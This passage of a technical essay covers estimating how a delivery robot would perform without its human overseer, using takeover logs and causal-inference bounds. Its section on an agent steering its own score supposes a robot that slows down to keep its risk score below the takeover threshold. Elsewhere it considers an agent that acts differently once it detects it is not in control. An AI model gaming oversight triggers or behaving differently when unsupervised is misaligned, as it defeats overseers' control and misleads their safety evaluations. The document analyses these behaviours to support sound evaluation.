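With a finite log, the ends of the interval are uncertain. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) deals with this in a study of other ways a conference might have matched reviewers to papers. Some of those matches had no chance of occurring under the original procedure, so their outcomes were missing. The outcomes were questionnaire ratings with a fixed lowest and highest score, so the study filled in the lowest score for every missing outcome, then the highest, and widened the resulting interval at both ends to allow for sampling error. For 10,000 deliveries, the same method would give a 95% interval from about 0.743 to 0.895. A million deliveries would narrow it to about 0.749 to 0.890, and adding more would hardly narrow it further.

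Removing the overseer would change the success rate by between −0.07 and +0.07, so the log doesn't establish whether the overseer helps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero, as these do. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the results were too wide to be useful.

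The interval can still settle some decisions. An operator who needs a success rate of at least 70% can remove the overseer without learning anything about proceeding, because the worst case is 75%. An operator who needs 90% can rule out removing the overseer, because the best case is 89%. If the required rate is 80%, the log doesn't determine whether the agent would meet it alone, and a single estimate of 0.872 or 0.75 would not show this uncertainty.

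Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how far the missing average may lie from the observed one. If the analyst assumes that proceeding succeeds no more often than braking, the upper end falls to 0.82. This could be reasonable if the overseers are experienced and chose to brake for good reasons. If the analyst instead assumes that the two success rates differ by at most 20 percentage points, the interval narrows to between 0.792 and 0.848. That interval excludes the true value of 0.764, and nothing in the log would reveal the mistake. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

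The strongest common assumption is that data are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. This assumption usually yields a single number, but Manski considers it rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. It seems particularly implausible for takeovers, because overseers intervene where they expect the agent to do badly.

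### Longer episodes

In a longer task, a missing action puts more than one reward in doubt. Consider an episode of N steps in which each reward lies between r_min and r_max. The log determines what the agent collects before its first takeover. If the analyst assumes nothing about what follows, each remaining step could contribute anything from r_min to r_max. The width of the interval for the agent's value is therefore

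(r_max − r_min) × average number of steps remaining at the first takeover

where an episode without a takeover counts as having no steps remaining. Suppose that at every step the agent has the same chance of entering the takeover region. The next table gives the width as a share of the full range of possible total rewards.

| Chance of a first takeover at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
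|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 37% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 41% | 91% | 99% |

With one takeover in a hundred steps, the log can narrow the range of possible values for the agent's expected total reward considerably on a ten-step task, but very little on a thousand-step one. When takeovers are rare, the width of this range grows roughly with the square of the episode's length, because an episode ten times as long is about ten times as likely to contain a takeover and has about ten times as many steps after it.

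The interval is shorter if the human sometimes does what the agent would have done, because the agent's value then becomes uncertain only at the first action that the log cannot contain. On the earlier route with 20 certain takeovers, for example, 36% of the agent's episodes never reach such an action. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the interval's width is 0.64. If the human never matched the agent's actions, the width would be 1, and the value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

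Tasks without a fixed end usually multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The width then depends on how soon the agent does something unknown. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning policies from a fixed log, uses a simulator in which any combination of state and action that the log covers too thinly sends the agent to a halt state, where it receives the lowest possible reward forever. If the simulator is accurate everywhere else, a policy's score there never exceeds its true value, and falls short by at most the full range of possible values times the average of γᵀ, where T is the time at which the policy first does something unknown. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of doing something unknown at each step, that average is about 0.5, so half of the full range remains undetermined. With a 0.1% chance, it is about 0.09. *MOReL* also proves that in some problems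 every method that learns only from the log can lose nearly this much, so the loss is partly due to the log itself.

A permanent halt is harsher than necessary if the agent could recover. Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate bounds one step at a time. Write L(s) for the lowest possible value from state s onwards. Then

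L(s) = Σₐ b(a|s) × { π(a|s) × [r(s,a) + γ × average L of the next state] + (1 − π(a|s)) × [r_min + γ × lowest L of any state] }

Here r(s,a) and the average over next states come from the log. The first square bracket covers the cases where the evaluated policy would have taken the logged action. In the other cases, the lower bound assumes that the agent gets the lowest reward and moves to the worst state, from which it can continue. The upper bound assumes the highest reward and the best state. For the single decision at the corner, the lower bound is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15 and the upper bound is 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85. Weighting these by 0.2 and adding 0.72 for the clear way gives 0.75 and 0.89 again. If a route has a narrow lane that never appears in the log, the possible next states must include that lane, and its worst case is the lowest reward at every step.

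Zhang and Bareinboim designed these bounds to hold even when something outside the recorded state influences both the action and the result. For example, the overseer who listens for footsteps might hear them at half of the visits and proceed only at the others. If proceeding succeeds 20% of the time without footsteps and never with them, the log shows a 20% success rate for proceeding, and the importance sampling estimate of the robot's success rate at the corner is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. The true rate is 0.22, which lies within the bounds of 0.145 to 0.645.

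This protection discards usable information where the agent had control. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two equally safe routes, its logged choice matches a fresh toss only half of the time, and the formula treats the other half as unknown. An analyst who knows that the agent itself chose, based only on the recorded state, can use ordinary averages in those states and assume the worst case only in the takeover region.

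The same kind of lower bound can guide learning in large problems. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings of another program playing twelve Atari games, with part of the screen hidden from the learner. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent, so shots to the centre looked better than they were, because the recorded player used them only when the opponent was out of position. The standard algorithm failed to learn an effective policy from these recordings. A version of it that assumed the lowest reward and a bad next state for every action not taken did better in all twelve games.

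Even the simplest bounds cannot answer some questions about the middle of an episode. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) considers worst-case bounds for a fixed sequence of actions, where an outcome counts as observed only if the logged actions match the whole sequence. These bounds cannot be restricted to the runs that would have passed through a given situation, because the log doesn't show which runs those are. For example, an analyst can bound the robot's success over all trips that start at the depot, but cannot use this method to bound it over only the trips on which the robot would have reached the lane.

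### Recorded proposals

The robot's own choice is the easier of the two unknowns at the corner to find out. At each step, the software passes the current observation to the agent, which assigns a probability to each action and draws one. A switch then sends either this action or the human's command to the motors. A system that records proposals keeps the agent running during a takeover and saves its proposed action along with the human's command.

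Saving the action probabilities is better than saving only the action drawn. With only the drawn actions from 100 visits to the corner, we would estimate the robot's probability of proceeding at about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A single saved set of probabilities gives the exact value for that state.

Knowing what the robot proposed at the corner narrows the interval for its value from 0.72–0.92 to 0.75–0.89. Proposals are most informative about an agent that mostly agrees with its overseer. If the robot proposed to brake in 95% of takeovers, its value would lie between 0.815 and 0.825, and the analyst would hardly need to know what happens after proceeding. If it always proposed to proceed, the interval would stay at 0.72–0.92.

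If the log includes the robot's proposals, the proof with two robots no longer applies, but the proof with two worlds still does. The robot proposes to proceed equally often in worlds A and B, so the two logs remain indistinguishable.

Suppose the saved proposal was to proceed, but the overseer braked and the delivery was late. An incident review might ask whether the delivery would have been on time if the overseer had done nothing. Parbhoo and colleagues point out that such retrospective questions generally require stronger assumptions than prospective ones about future cases. Here, knowing both success rates would not be enough. Braking fails in half of the visits and proceeding would succeed in a tenth of all visits, but the rates do not show how often these are the same visits. If the two groups never overlap, proceeding would have saved none of the failed deliveries. If they overlap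 as much as possible, it would have saved 0.1/0.5 = 20% of them. Even a reviewer who knew every rate in the example could therefore conclude only that the chance of this delivery being on time was between 0 and 20%.

### When a proposal stops describing the agent

In a takeover that lasts several steps, only the first proposal shows what the agent would have done at that point in its own run. Suppose the overseer brakes, waits for ten seconds and then edges round the corner, while the robot makes ten proposals per second. By the second proposal, the robot is in a state that the human's braking helped to create. The later proposals still show how the robot would act in such states, but it might never have reached them on its own. The hundred proposals made during the wait do not describe a journey the robot could have taken, because the earlier ones had no effect on the situations in which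 it made the later ones. Counting all the proposals equally would also give long takeovers far more influence than short ones. To estimate what the agent does on arrival at the corner, the analyst should use only the first proposal from each takeover.

If the agent has a memory, that memory fills during a takeover with observations that result from the human's choices, as with the drones of Conrad and colleagues. At the first step of the first takeover in an episode, the memory still reflects only the agent's own driving. After that, the agent's proposals may depend partly on what the human did. Developers could freeze the memory during takeovers, update it with the human's actions, or update it with the agent's own unexecuted proposals, and each choice may lead to different proposals from the same observation. Saving the memory with each proposal records the agent's state, but does not show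 what the memory would have contained had the agent kept control.

If the agent can detect that it is not in control, for example because its input includes the switch position, its proposals can also differ from the actions it would take if it were in control. It may have learned little about what to propose during takeovers, because those proposals had no consequences in training. An analyst can check for this difference by running the frozen agent on the same recorded states with the switch set to autonomous.

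If training continues while the log accumulates, the logged proposals come from different versions of the agent. Suppose half of the takeovers at the corner date from an earlier version that proposed to proceed 40% of the time, and half from the current version, which always proposes to proceed. The pooled rate is 70%, which matches neither version, and the pooled interval is 0.75 to 0.89. The current version's true value is 0.74, just below an interval that was supposed to cover the worst case.

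### What existing systems store

Some systems already save both actions. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars under a human mentor who could take the wheel in dangerous situations. For each step, their system stores the state, the agent's action, the mentor's action, whether the mentor intervened, and the next state. Whether the mentor intervenes depends on the agent's action as well as the state, so these takeovers can be vetoes. The record does not include a reward, because the method learns from the takeovers. It also does not include the agent's version. An analyst could use the record to compare the agent's actions with the mentor's, but would need to add a measure of success to calculate the value of either, and would need the order of the records to work out which version of the agent proposed each action.

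More recent designs store more so that the log can serve as evidence in later audits. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a software layer around a robot that records what the agent proposed, what the safety rules allowed, what the robot executed, why anyone intervened and the final outcome. The human's authority can range from approving actions in advance to taking direct control. This distinction is useful for evaluation because a refused approval and a full takeover leave different gaps in the data, and a log that marked both as interventions would hide the difference.

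*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) goes furthest in making proposals reproducible. Its controller for surgical instruments has a separate component for each phase of an operation. At every step, the log records the proposals of all these components, including those the controller did not select, and each stage in turning the selected proposal into a physical command. An auditor can recompute the whole chain from the saved observation and the frozen version of the policy, and check that the result matches the command the controller issued. The auditor can also switch off one safety rule and recompute the command to see exactly what the instrument would have received without that rule. How that command would have affected the tissue remains unknown, in the same way as the outcome of proceeding at the corner.

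Gao and colleagues recommend keeping the proposed and executed actions separately identifiable throughout a takeover. They also recommend recording what triggered the takeover, when each stretch of human or autonomous control began and ended, and how the episode turned out. If the agent learns while collecting data, they recommend recording the policy version too. Their reasons mostly concern training, because learning from corrections requires identifying which actions were corrections, but the same fields provide most of what is needed for evaluation.

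They also advise marking missing data explicitly, which matters for software that pauses the agent while a human drives. If such a system fills the empty proposal field with the executed command, the delivery robot will appear to have proposed the overseer's command at every visit to the corner. The interval for its value then shrinks to the single point 0.82, and nothing in the log shows that data are missing.

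## Estimating past the takeover boundary from nearby states

Even with reliable recorded proposals, the analyst does not know how often the robot would get round the blind corner if it proceeded. But the robot keeps control in slightly safer places, and its results there may help the analyst estimate how it would do at the corner. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how quickly performance changes from one place to the next, which the analyst has to assume.

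### Comparing outcomes at a threshold

Suppose the robot's software logs a risk score from 0 to 1 for each situation, and the overseer takes over whenever the score reaches 0.6. Bends that score 0.59 and 0.61 are almost equally hard, but the robot handles the first and the overseer handles the second. If robots across the city succeed at 70% of the bends just below the threshold, and overseers succeed at 75% of those just above it, takeover seems to raise the success rate near the threshold by 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this comparison regression discontinuity.

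It relies on an assumption of continuity. For each score, imagine two averages: the success rate if the robot kept control at every bend with that score, and the success rate if the overseer always took over. The log shows only the robot's average below 0.6 and only the overseer's above it. If neither average jumps at 0.6, then

(overseer's success rate as the score falls towards 0.6) − (robot's success rate as the score rises towards 0.6) = average effect of takeover at a score of 0.6

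Analysts usually fit a straight line to the nearby data on each side, giving the closest points the most weight, and read off the line's value at the threshold. Only data near the threshold help, so the estimate is often noisy. With 200 bends on each side, the standard error of the difference would be at least 4.5 percentage points, and an analyst could hardly tell a true effect of 5 points from no effect.

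The result also holds only at the threshold of 0.6. It can help an operator decide whether to move the threshold slightly, because if takeover raises the success rate there, overseers should take over a little earlier. But it does not establish how the robot would do alone at a score of 0.8. The useful figure for that question is the robot's own 70% success rate just below the threshold, in the riskiest situations where it still acts.

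### Classifiers that hand cases to a person

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies regression discontinuity to a setting closely related to human takeover. In a deferring system, a classifier labels some cases itself and passes the others to a human expert. Each case gets a score estimating whether the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right, and every case scoring above a threshold goes to the expert. The paper traces regression discontinuity to a 1960 study by Thistlethwaite and Campbell of whether public recognition made students more likely to win scholarships.

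An analyst can learn more with access to the model. A developer, for example, can often run the model on the deferred cases too and compare its unused labels with the correct ones. This shows how deferring affected accuracy in each case. It helped if only the expert was right, hurt if only the model was right, and otherwise made no difference. The average effect over all deferred cases is the expert's accuracy on them minus the model's.

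Palomba and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the accuracy of the whole system minus that of the model alone, not the average effect among deferred cases. The reported difference equals that effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred. If the expert takes a tenth of the cases and is right 26.5 percentage points more often on them than the model would be, overall accuracy rises by only 2.65 points.

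In other settings, the model's labels for the deferred cases are missing, perhaps because running the model is costly or its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. For these settings, Palomba and colleagues prove that, under continuity, the jump in accuracy at the threshold equals the effect of deferring there. The proof is the same as for the bends, with correct labels in place of successful deliveries.

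They tested both approaches with seven deferring systems on five datasets, varying the share of cases left to the model from 10% to 90%. The middle column of the table covers the most accurate system for each dataset. Effects are in percentage points of accuracy, and a positive number means accuracy was higher with the expert.

| Dataset and task | Average effect among all deferred cases | Effect at the threshold |
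|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 50,000 cases | +9.5 if the expert takes every case, +41.7 if the model keeps 90% | −35.6 if the model keeps 20%, not significant at 40–50%, +48.5 at 60% |
| Photographs of objects, 10,000 | +1.9 if the expert takes every case, +26.5 if the model keeps 90% | mostly not significant |
| Offensive posts, 25,000 | +1.9 if the expert takes every case, +29.5 if the model keeps 90% | +34.8 for one system at 90%, otherwise mostly not significant |
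| Shapes of galaxies, 10,000 | negative if the model keeps less than 70%, +9.6 at 90% but not significant | a few significant negative effects |
| Chest X-rays, 4,400 | up to +20.9, if the model keeps 80% | mostly not significant |

On the synthetic data, the effect at the threshold changes sign where the system is most accurate. This is expected, because at the best threshold it makes no difference whether the expert or the model takes the next case. On the real data, the estimates at the threshold were rarely conclusive. Palomba and colleagues suggest that this is because the test sets were small and the expert and model differed little near the threshold. The X-ray test set, for instance, had only about 880 images, and few of them would have been close to any one threshold.

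Comparing labels across all deferred cases was much more informative and allowed a breakdown by group. On the X-rays, deferring raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26.2 points but had no statistically significant effect for female patients. This approach does not carry over to the delivery robot. The correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who labels it, so a label that nobody used can still be checked. An overridden proposal to proceed has no known correct answer to compare against, because the overseer's braking changed what happened next. An analyst could use the approach to score the robot's perception, such as whether it noticed a parked van, but not its driving.

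### An agent that steers its own score

Continuity can fail if the agent influences the score. A robot that has learned to avoid takeovers might slow down before a bend to keep its score at 0.59. Suppose that if it didn't do this, 100 bends would score just below the threshold and 100 just above it. On each side, 60 would be in wide streets, where the robot succeeds 90% of the time, and 40 in narrow ones, where it succeeds 40% of the time. The robot's success rate would be 70% on both sides.

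Now suppose slowing down moves the 60 wide-street bends from just above the threshold to just below it. The log shows that the robot succeeds at 124/160 = 77.5% of the bends just below the threshold. The 40 bends left just above it are all in narrow streets, where the robot alone would succeed only 40% of the time. The robot's average success rate therefore drops sharply at the threshold, and extending the 77.5% across it would overestimate the rate just above by 37.5 percentage points.

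Palomba and colleagues describe three tests that can expose such problems. The first compares the number of cases on either side of the threshold, which would be 160 and 40 here. The second compares features that the takeover cannot have affected, such as street width. Three quarters of the bends just below the threshold would be in wide streets, and none of those just above it would be. The third checks for jumps at scores where control does not switch, such as 0.4. A jump there casts doubt on continuity at 0.6, but the absence of one does not prove continuity. None of the tests provides observations of the robot acting above the threshold.

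*Treatment Effects in the Regression Discontinuity Model with Counterfactual Cutoff* (2025) extends the method to changes in the threshold and counts the distortion of the score as part of the policy's effect. This matters for a learning agent because it may no longer have a reason to slow down once the overseer is gone. A frozen version would keep slowing down, but one that kept learning might not.

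Anything else that changes at 0.6 will also distort the comparison. If the software sounds an alarm at that score, pedestrians may step back, and anyone reading the log will credit the overseer with the result. The overseer may also concentrate harder after a takeover request. Palomba and colleagues cite experiments in which telling people that a model had deferred a case to them changed their accuracy.

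Later takeovers cause a different error, which none of these tests would detect. Suppose that after a bend just below the threshold, half of all trips need no takeover, and 90% of them succeed. The other half reach a blind corner, where the overseer takes over and 50% succeed. The log shows a 70% success rate for trips on which the robot kept control at the bend. If the robot kept control at the corner too, 22% of those trips would succeed, and the overall rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 56%. The 70% is the success rate when the robot keeps control at the bend but the overseer can still take over later. To evaluate the robot by itself, the analyst can use only what happens before the next takeover.

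### Limiting how fast performance can change

In the running example, suppose every blind corner has a score of 0.8 and there are no other takeovers. The log then has no takeovers just above the threshold of 0.6, so the effect of takeover there is unknown. The robot's results below the threshold are still usable. Suppose its success rate falls steadily from 100% at a score of 0 to 70% just below 0.6, and averages 90% over all clear-way deliveries, as before.

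Khan and colleagues extrapolate from such results by assuming a limit on how steeply the average reward can change between states (a Lipschitz assumption). If the slope is at most L, the average rewards in two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. The corner is 0.2 from the threshold, so with L = 1, the robot's average reward in the corner lies between 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The robot's value then lies between 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90.

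The robot's true success rate at the corner is 22% and its true value is 0.764, both outside their intervals. At an ordinary bend the robot can see what is coming, and its performance declines gradually as the bend gets sharper. It cannot see around a blind corner, so the danger rises abruptly there. Between the threshold and the corner, the risk score rises by only 0.2 while the success rate falls by 48 percentage points.

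| Slope limit L | Robot's success rate at the corner | Robot's value alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 60% to 80% | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| 1 | 50% to 90% | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| 2.4 | 22% to 100% | 0.764 to 0.92 |
| 3.5 or more | 0% to 100% | 0.72 to 0.92 |

The interval includes the true value only if L is at least 2.4, and at that point it is nearly as wide as the worst-case bounds in the last row. Recorded proposals would not correct the error of choosing L = 1. Braking contributes only 0.15 to the robot's success rate, so the total of at least 0.5 implied by L = 1 requires proceeding to succeed at least half of the time, which rules out the true rate of 10%.

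The right value of L can't be determined from the log. Khan and colleagues note that the steepest change among the states where the agent acts is only a lower limit, because performance may change faster in the takeover region. Here the slope below the threshold is 0.5, but even L = 1 could still be too small. They recommend starting from the decision and asking which values of L would support it. An operator who needs an overall success rate of 80% could remove the overseer if L were at most 1.5, because the robot would then succeed at at least 40% of the corners. Someone who knows the streets would have to judge whether L is plausibly that low.

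With many states and several features, the calculation is the same but compares each takeover state with every state where the agent acts. For a takeover state s, the lower bound on the agent's average reward is

the largest value, over all states s′ where the agent acts, of [average reward in s′ − L × distance from s to s′]

The upper bound is the smallest value of the same expression with a plus sign. If rewards have a known range, the analyst clips the bounds to that range. Averaging the bounds over the takeover states, weighted by how often each occurs, gives bounds on the uncertain part of the agent's value. The analyst then adds the part that the log determines.

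Khan and colleagues first write this as an optimisation problem with a slope limit for every pair of states. For n states, a general solver might need on the order of n⁵ steps. They then prove that limits between two takeover states never tighten the bounds, because by the triangle inequality, going from a known state to a takeover state through another takeover state is never shorter than going directly. The formula therefore gives the exact solution in about n² steps. For 10,000 states, that is about 100 million steps instead of 10²⁰.

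As the sample grows, these bounds approach the narrowest ones that the slope limit allows, but slowly when states have many features. With one feature, halving the mean squared error of the bound takes about three times as much data. With eight, it takes about 32 times as much. States with many features also tend to be far apart, which makes the bounds loose. Replacing the features with a single risk score avoids both problems, but then a blind corner and a sharp bend in fog count as the same state if they have the same score.

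### Two tests of the slope limit

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on real datasets with artificial gaps, so they could check the answers. In a yeast dataset with eight measurements per record, the possible actions were four class labels, and a correct label earned a reward of 1. The logging policy matched the evaluated policy, except that it never chose labels to which the evaluated policy gave a probability below 5%. With 10,000 records, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of runs for L = 3 and 98% for L = 4 and L = 5. Worst-case bounds did so in 99% of runs.

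With L = 2 the figure was about 10%, and with L = 1 it was zero. In nearly all of the failures, the fitted success rates in the region the log covered already changed faster than the limit allowed, so no valid interval existed. Data can therefore sometimes rule out a slope limit that is too small, but the delivery robot's log cannot rule out L = 1, because the steep drop occurs only where the overseer takes over.

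Their other dataset came from the front page of the web portal Yahoo in May 2009, where software had chosen the featured article at random. They simulated a more selective policy that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, those who scored at most 0.5 on one measure. They then used the simulated policy's log to evaluate policies that restricted fewer users. With a cutoff of 0.25, for instance, users who scored between 0.25 and 0.5 could see articles that they never saw in the log. They compared the results with an independent estimate from the randomised data.

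A fitted model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated the value of these policies. For a cutoff of 0.25, where 16.8% of the data lacked overlap, the slope bounds with L = 1 were 73.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. They were 91.5% narrower for a cutoff of 0.4, where 4.3% of the data lacked overlap. At larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomised data. The method worked well because users differed only gradually across the cutoff. But someone may have set a takeover threshold because they know that conditions change sharply beyond it.

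For takeovers, it may be safer to assume only the direction in which success changes with risk. Khan and colleagues mention that in medicine, outcomes plausibly never improve as a patient's risk score rises. If the robot's success rate also never improves as its risk score rises, it succeeds at no more than 70% of the corners. Together with the recorded proposals, this limit puts the robot's value between 0.75 and 0.86. This interval contains the truth and is narrower than the worst-case interval of 0.75 to 0.89, but it would also fail if the score ranked some situations wrongly.

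### Carrying the effect of takeover inwards

Another approach is to assume that the effect of takeover is the same everywhere. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) does this for logging rules with any number of actions and features. It first defines a local version of the probability that the log contains an action, which is the logging rule's average probability of that action over a small ball around a state, in the limit as the ball shrinks. For the action of leaving the robot in control, this limit is 0 inside the takeover region, 1 where the robot always has control, and 1/2 on a smooth boundary between the two.

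With a ball of a fixed small size, every state near the boundary gets a local probability between 0 and 1. Narita and colleagues keep only those states, estimate the difference in average reward between the actions after adjusting for the local probability, and then apply that difference to every state. The analyst must be able to work out what the logging rule would do in states that never occurred, which is easy if the rule is a software threshold but not if it is an overseer's unwritten judgement.

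Across the city, takeover raised the success rate by 5 points at the threshold. If the effect were the same at the blind corner, the robot's value would be 0.82 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. The true effect at the corner is 28 points, from 22% to 50%, so this estimate of the robot's value is too high. Such estimates are likely to be too high in practice, because a sensible operator reserves takeovers for situations where they help most.

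When the difference is constant, the method can do much better than a reward model. In a simulation with 50,000 records, five actions and a deterministic logging rule, its bias was about 0.047. A linear reward model, which also assumed a constant difference but incorrectly modeled how rewards depended on the other features, had a bias of 0.342.

Narita and colleagues also applied the method to 89,486 new customers of the online marketplace Mercari. Software had offered a coupon to the 80% of customers with the largest predicted rise in spending. Those who got the offer spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the threshold, however, the offer appeared to raise spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the size of the ball. The lowest estimate used only 2,758 customers and had a standard error of 59%.

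From these estimates, they calculated that offering more coupons would raise purchases by $80 to $134 for each extra dollar of coupon cost, well above the $10 needed to break even. They acknowledge that unless the effect is constant, this supports lowering the threshold only slightly. Similarly, an overseer's log would support small changes to the takeover threshold, but not removing the overseer.

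Other methods let the effect vary. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) estimates how fast the effect is changing at the threshold and extends the effect in a straight line from there. If the robot's success rate is falling by 0.5 per unit of score at the threshold and the overseer's is level, the effect grows from 5 points at 0.6 to 15 points at 0.8. The estimate of the robot's value drops to 0.79, which is closer to the true value but still too high. Away from the threshold, the effect stayed about the same in one of the study's two applications and varied in the other.

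*Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) uses several features to find a better match for each case. Applied to takeovers, the method would find a place on the boundary where the overseer succeeds as often as at the blind corner, and use the robot's success rate there as the estimate for the corner. This assumes that places rank in the same order of difficulty for the robot and the overseer. The method would fail in places that are hard for the robot but not for people, which is where one would expect takeovers.

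A log from a depot with a higher takeover threshold would require less guesswork. Suppose another depot uses the same robots, but humans there take over only at a score of 0.85. Its robots succeed at 73% of bends just below 0.6, compared with 70% at the first depot, and at 25% of blind corners. If the three-point gap between depots is the same at every score, the first depot's robots would succeed at 22% of blind corners, which is correct. Palomba and colleagues consider this kind of design the most compelling way to extrapolate when the model's unused predictions are missing. Natsubori and colleagues likewise use logs from other domains when a logging policy is completely deterministic. Tanaka and colleagues need no other domain because they use the natural variation in which items people click, but an overridden robot produces no comparable variation.

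### Weights from earlier states

The overseer always brakes at the corner, but a few streets earlier nobody knows whether the robot will reach a corner or a clear road, so braking and driving on both have a positive probability. *DOLCE* therefore calculates importance weights from an earlier state. Each weight is the probability of the action under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the logging policy, both conditioned on that earlier state.

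An estimator could treat proceeding at the corner and normal driving as the same action, driving on. From the depot, the robot alone would drive on in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% of deliveries and brake in 6%. In the log, it drives on in 80% and the overseer brakes in 20%. The weights are therefore 0.94/0.8 = 1.175 and 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. They average 1, which hides the fact that the log has no cases of proceeding at the corner. The weighted average reward is 0.8 × 1.175 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.876. This would be the robot's value if proceeding at the corner succeeded 90% of the time, because the weighting replaces the missing cases at the corner with cases of driving on along the clear way.

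*DOLCE* therefore adds a reward model, as the doubly robust estimator does. In the example, the estimate becomes

0.876 + 0.14 × (predicted success rate of driving on at the corner − predicted success rate of driving on along the clear way)

A model that predicts the true difference, −0.8, gives the true value of 0.764. The model can be wrong about both rates, as long as it is wrong by the same amount for each. *DOLCE* calls this condition residual invariance. Once the earlier state and the action are fixed, the model's error must not depend on the current state. This is weaker than requiring a correct model, but the log contains no direct evidence about the difference either.

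Overlap must also hold given the earlier state, as it does here, and the logging policy must depend only on the current state. An overseer who is quicker to intervene because they saw the robot wobble two streets back would violate the second condition.

In simulations that met these conditions, with 1,000 records and five actions, the standard methods' errors rose sharply as the share of records with a forced action increased, while *DOLCE*'s error stayed near zero over most of the range. A test on intensive-care records was less informative. It evaluated a new policy for deciding whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure, with success defined as adequate pressure an hour later. *DOLCE* estimated the policy's success rate at 95.3%, and the standard methods gave 95.3% or 95.4%. Nobody knows the true rate, and patients reached the target so often that the estimates were unlikely to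 differ much.

### Assuming a shape for the curve

If the robot's success rate followed a straight line at all scores, the analyst could extend the line from below the threshold. It would reach 60% at a score of 0.8, which gives a value of 0.84. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which such assumptions determine an average effect. When all relevant influences are recorded, it requires that no two candidate descriptions of the world agree wherever the log has data but imply different averages. The two worlds that differed only in what happens after proceeding at the corner violate this condition.

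Straight lines and other polynomials, which are weighted sums of powers of the score, meet the condition. Two polynomials that agree over any range of scores, however short, agree everywhere. With unlimited data from below the threshold, an analyst who knew that the success rate was a polynomial could therefore calculate it at 0.8. Cai and colleagues note that earlier work on regression discontinuity could identify the average effect over the whole population only under strong linearity assumptions.

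In practice, though, polynomials that are almost indistinguishable below the threshold can differ widely above it. For a score s, the line 1 − 0.5s and the curve 1 − 0.5s − 33s²⁰ differ by at most about 0.12 percentage points below 0.6. At 0.8, the line gives 60% and the curve gives about 22%, which is the true rate. To tell them apart reliably, the analyst would need hundreds of thousands of deliveries with scores just below the threshold. Under the finite-sample guarantee that Cai and colleagues prove, halving the error can take roughly 16 times as much data. They add that the analyst cannot use the log to test whether the true curve belongs to the assumed class.

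### Simulators

A simulator also extrapolates, but from a model of how the world works instead of a curve fitted to past results. Like a reward model, it can fit the log well and still be wrong about states past the takeover boundary. However, it breaks the unknown success rate into parts, some of which the analyst may be able to check.

Suppose a simulation of the blind corner needs the robot's stopping distance, how often someone is behind the corner, and how people react to a robot that keeps going. Engineers can measure the stopping distance on a closed course. They can use the robot's cameras to count the people who appear after the overseer brakes, and they might find someone on 90% of visits. If the simulated pedestrians never step aside, proceeding succeeds 10% of the time and the robot's value is 0.764. If half of them step aside in time, proceeding succeeds 55% of the time and the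 value is 0.827. The engineers cannot tell from the log which version is right, because no pedestrian at the corner has ever met a robot that did not stop.

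## Evaluation questions that need no data on the agent in takeover states

An analyst cannot learn from the log what happens when the robot proceeds at the blind corner, but some useful questions do not depend on that. The analyst can often change the quantity to be estimated and get a precise answer without guessing, though each change gives up some information about the agent.

### A new agent under the same overseer

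An operator who plans to keep the overseer needs to estimate the value of the agent and overseer together. In the takeover region, the human chooses the actions in both the log and the planned deployment, so the importance weight is h(a|s)/h(a|s) = 1. Elsewhere, the weight is the new agent's probability of the logged action divided by the old agent's. Overlap is therefore needed only in states where the agent has control.

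Suppose the current robot picks the pavement or the cycle lane with equal probability on the clear way and succeeds 95% of the time on the pavement and 85% in the cycle lane, averaging 90% as before. A new version would take the pavement 80% of the time. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the pavement and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the cycle lane, so the new version's estimated success rate on the clear way is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.93. If the overseer still brakes at every corner, 84.4% of the new version's deliveries would succeed (0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.844), up from 82%.

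This target does not depend on what the agent would do at the corner. Of the three earlier versions of the robot, one never proceeds there, one proceeds 70% of the time, and one always proceeds. All three have a value of 0.82 with the overseer, but their values without the overseer differ. A developer who selects versions by their performance with the overseer therefore has no reason to avoid the one that performs worst without it.

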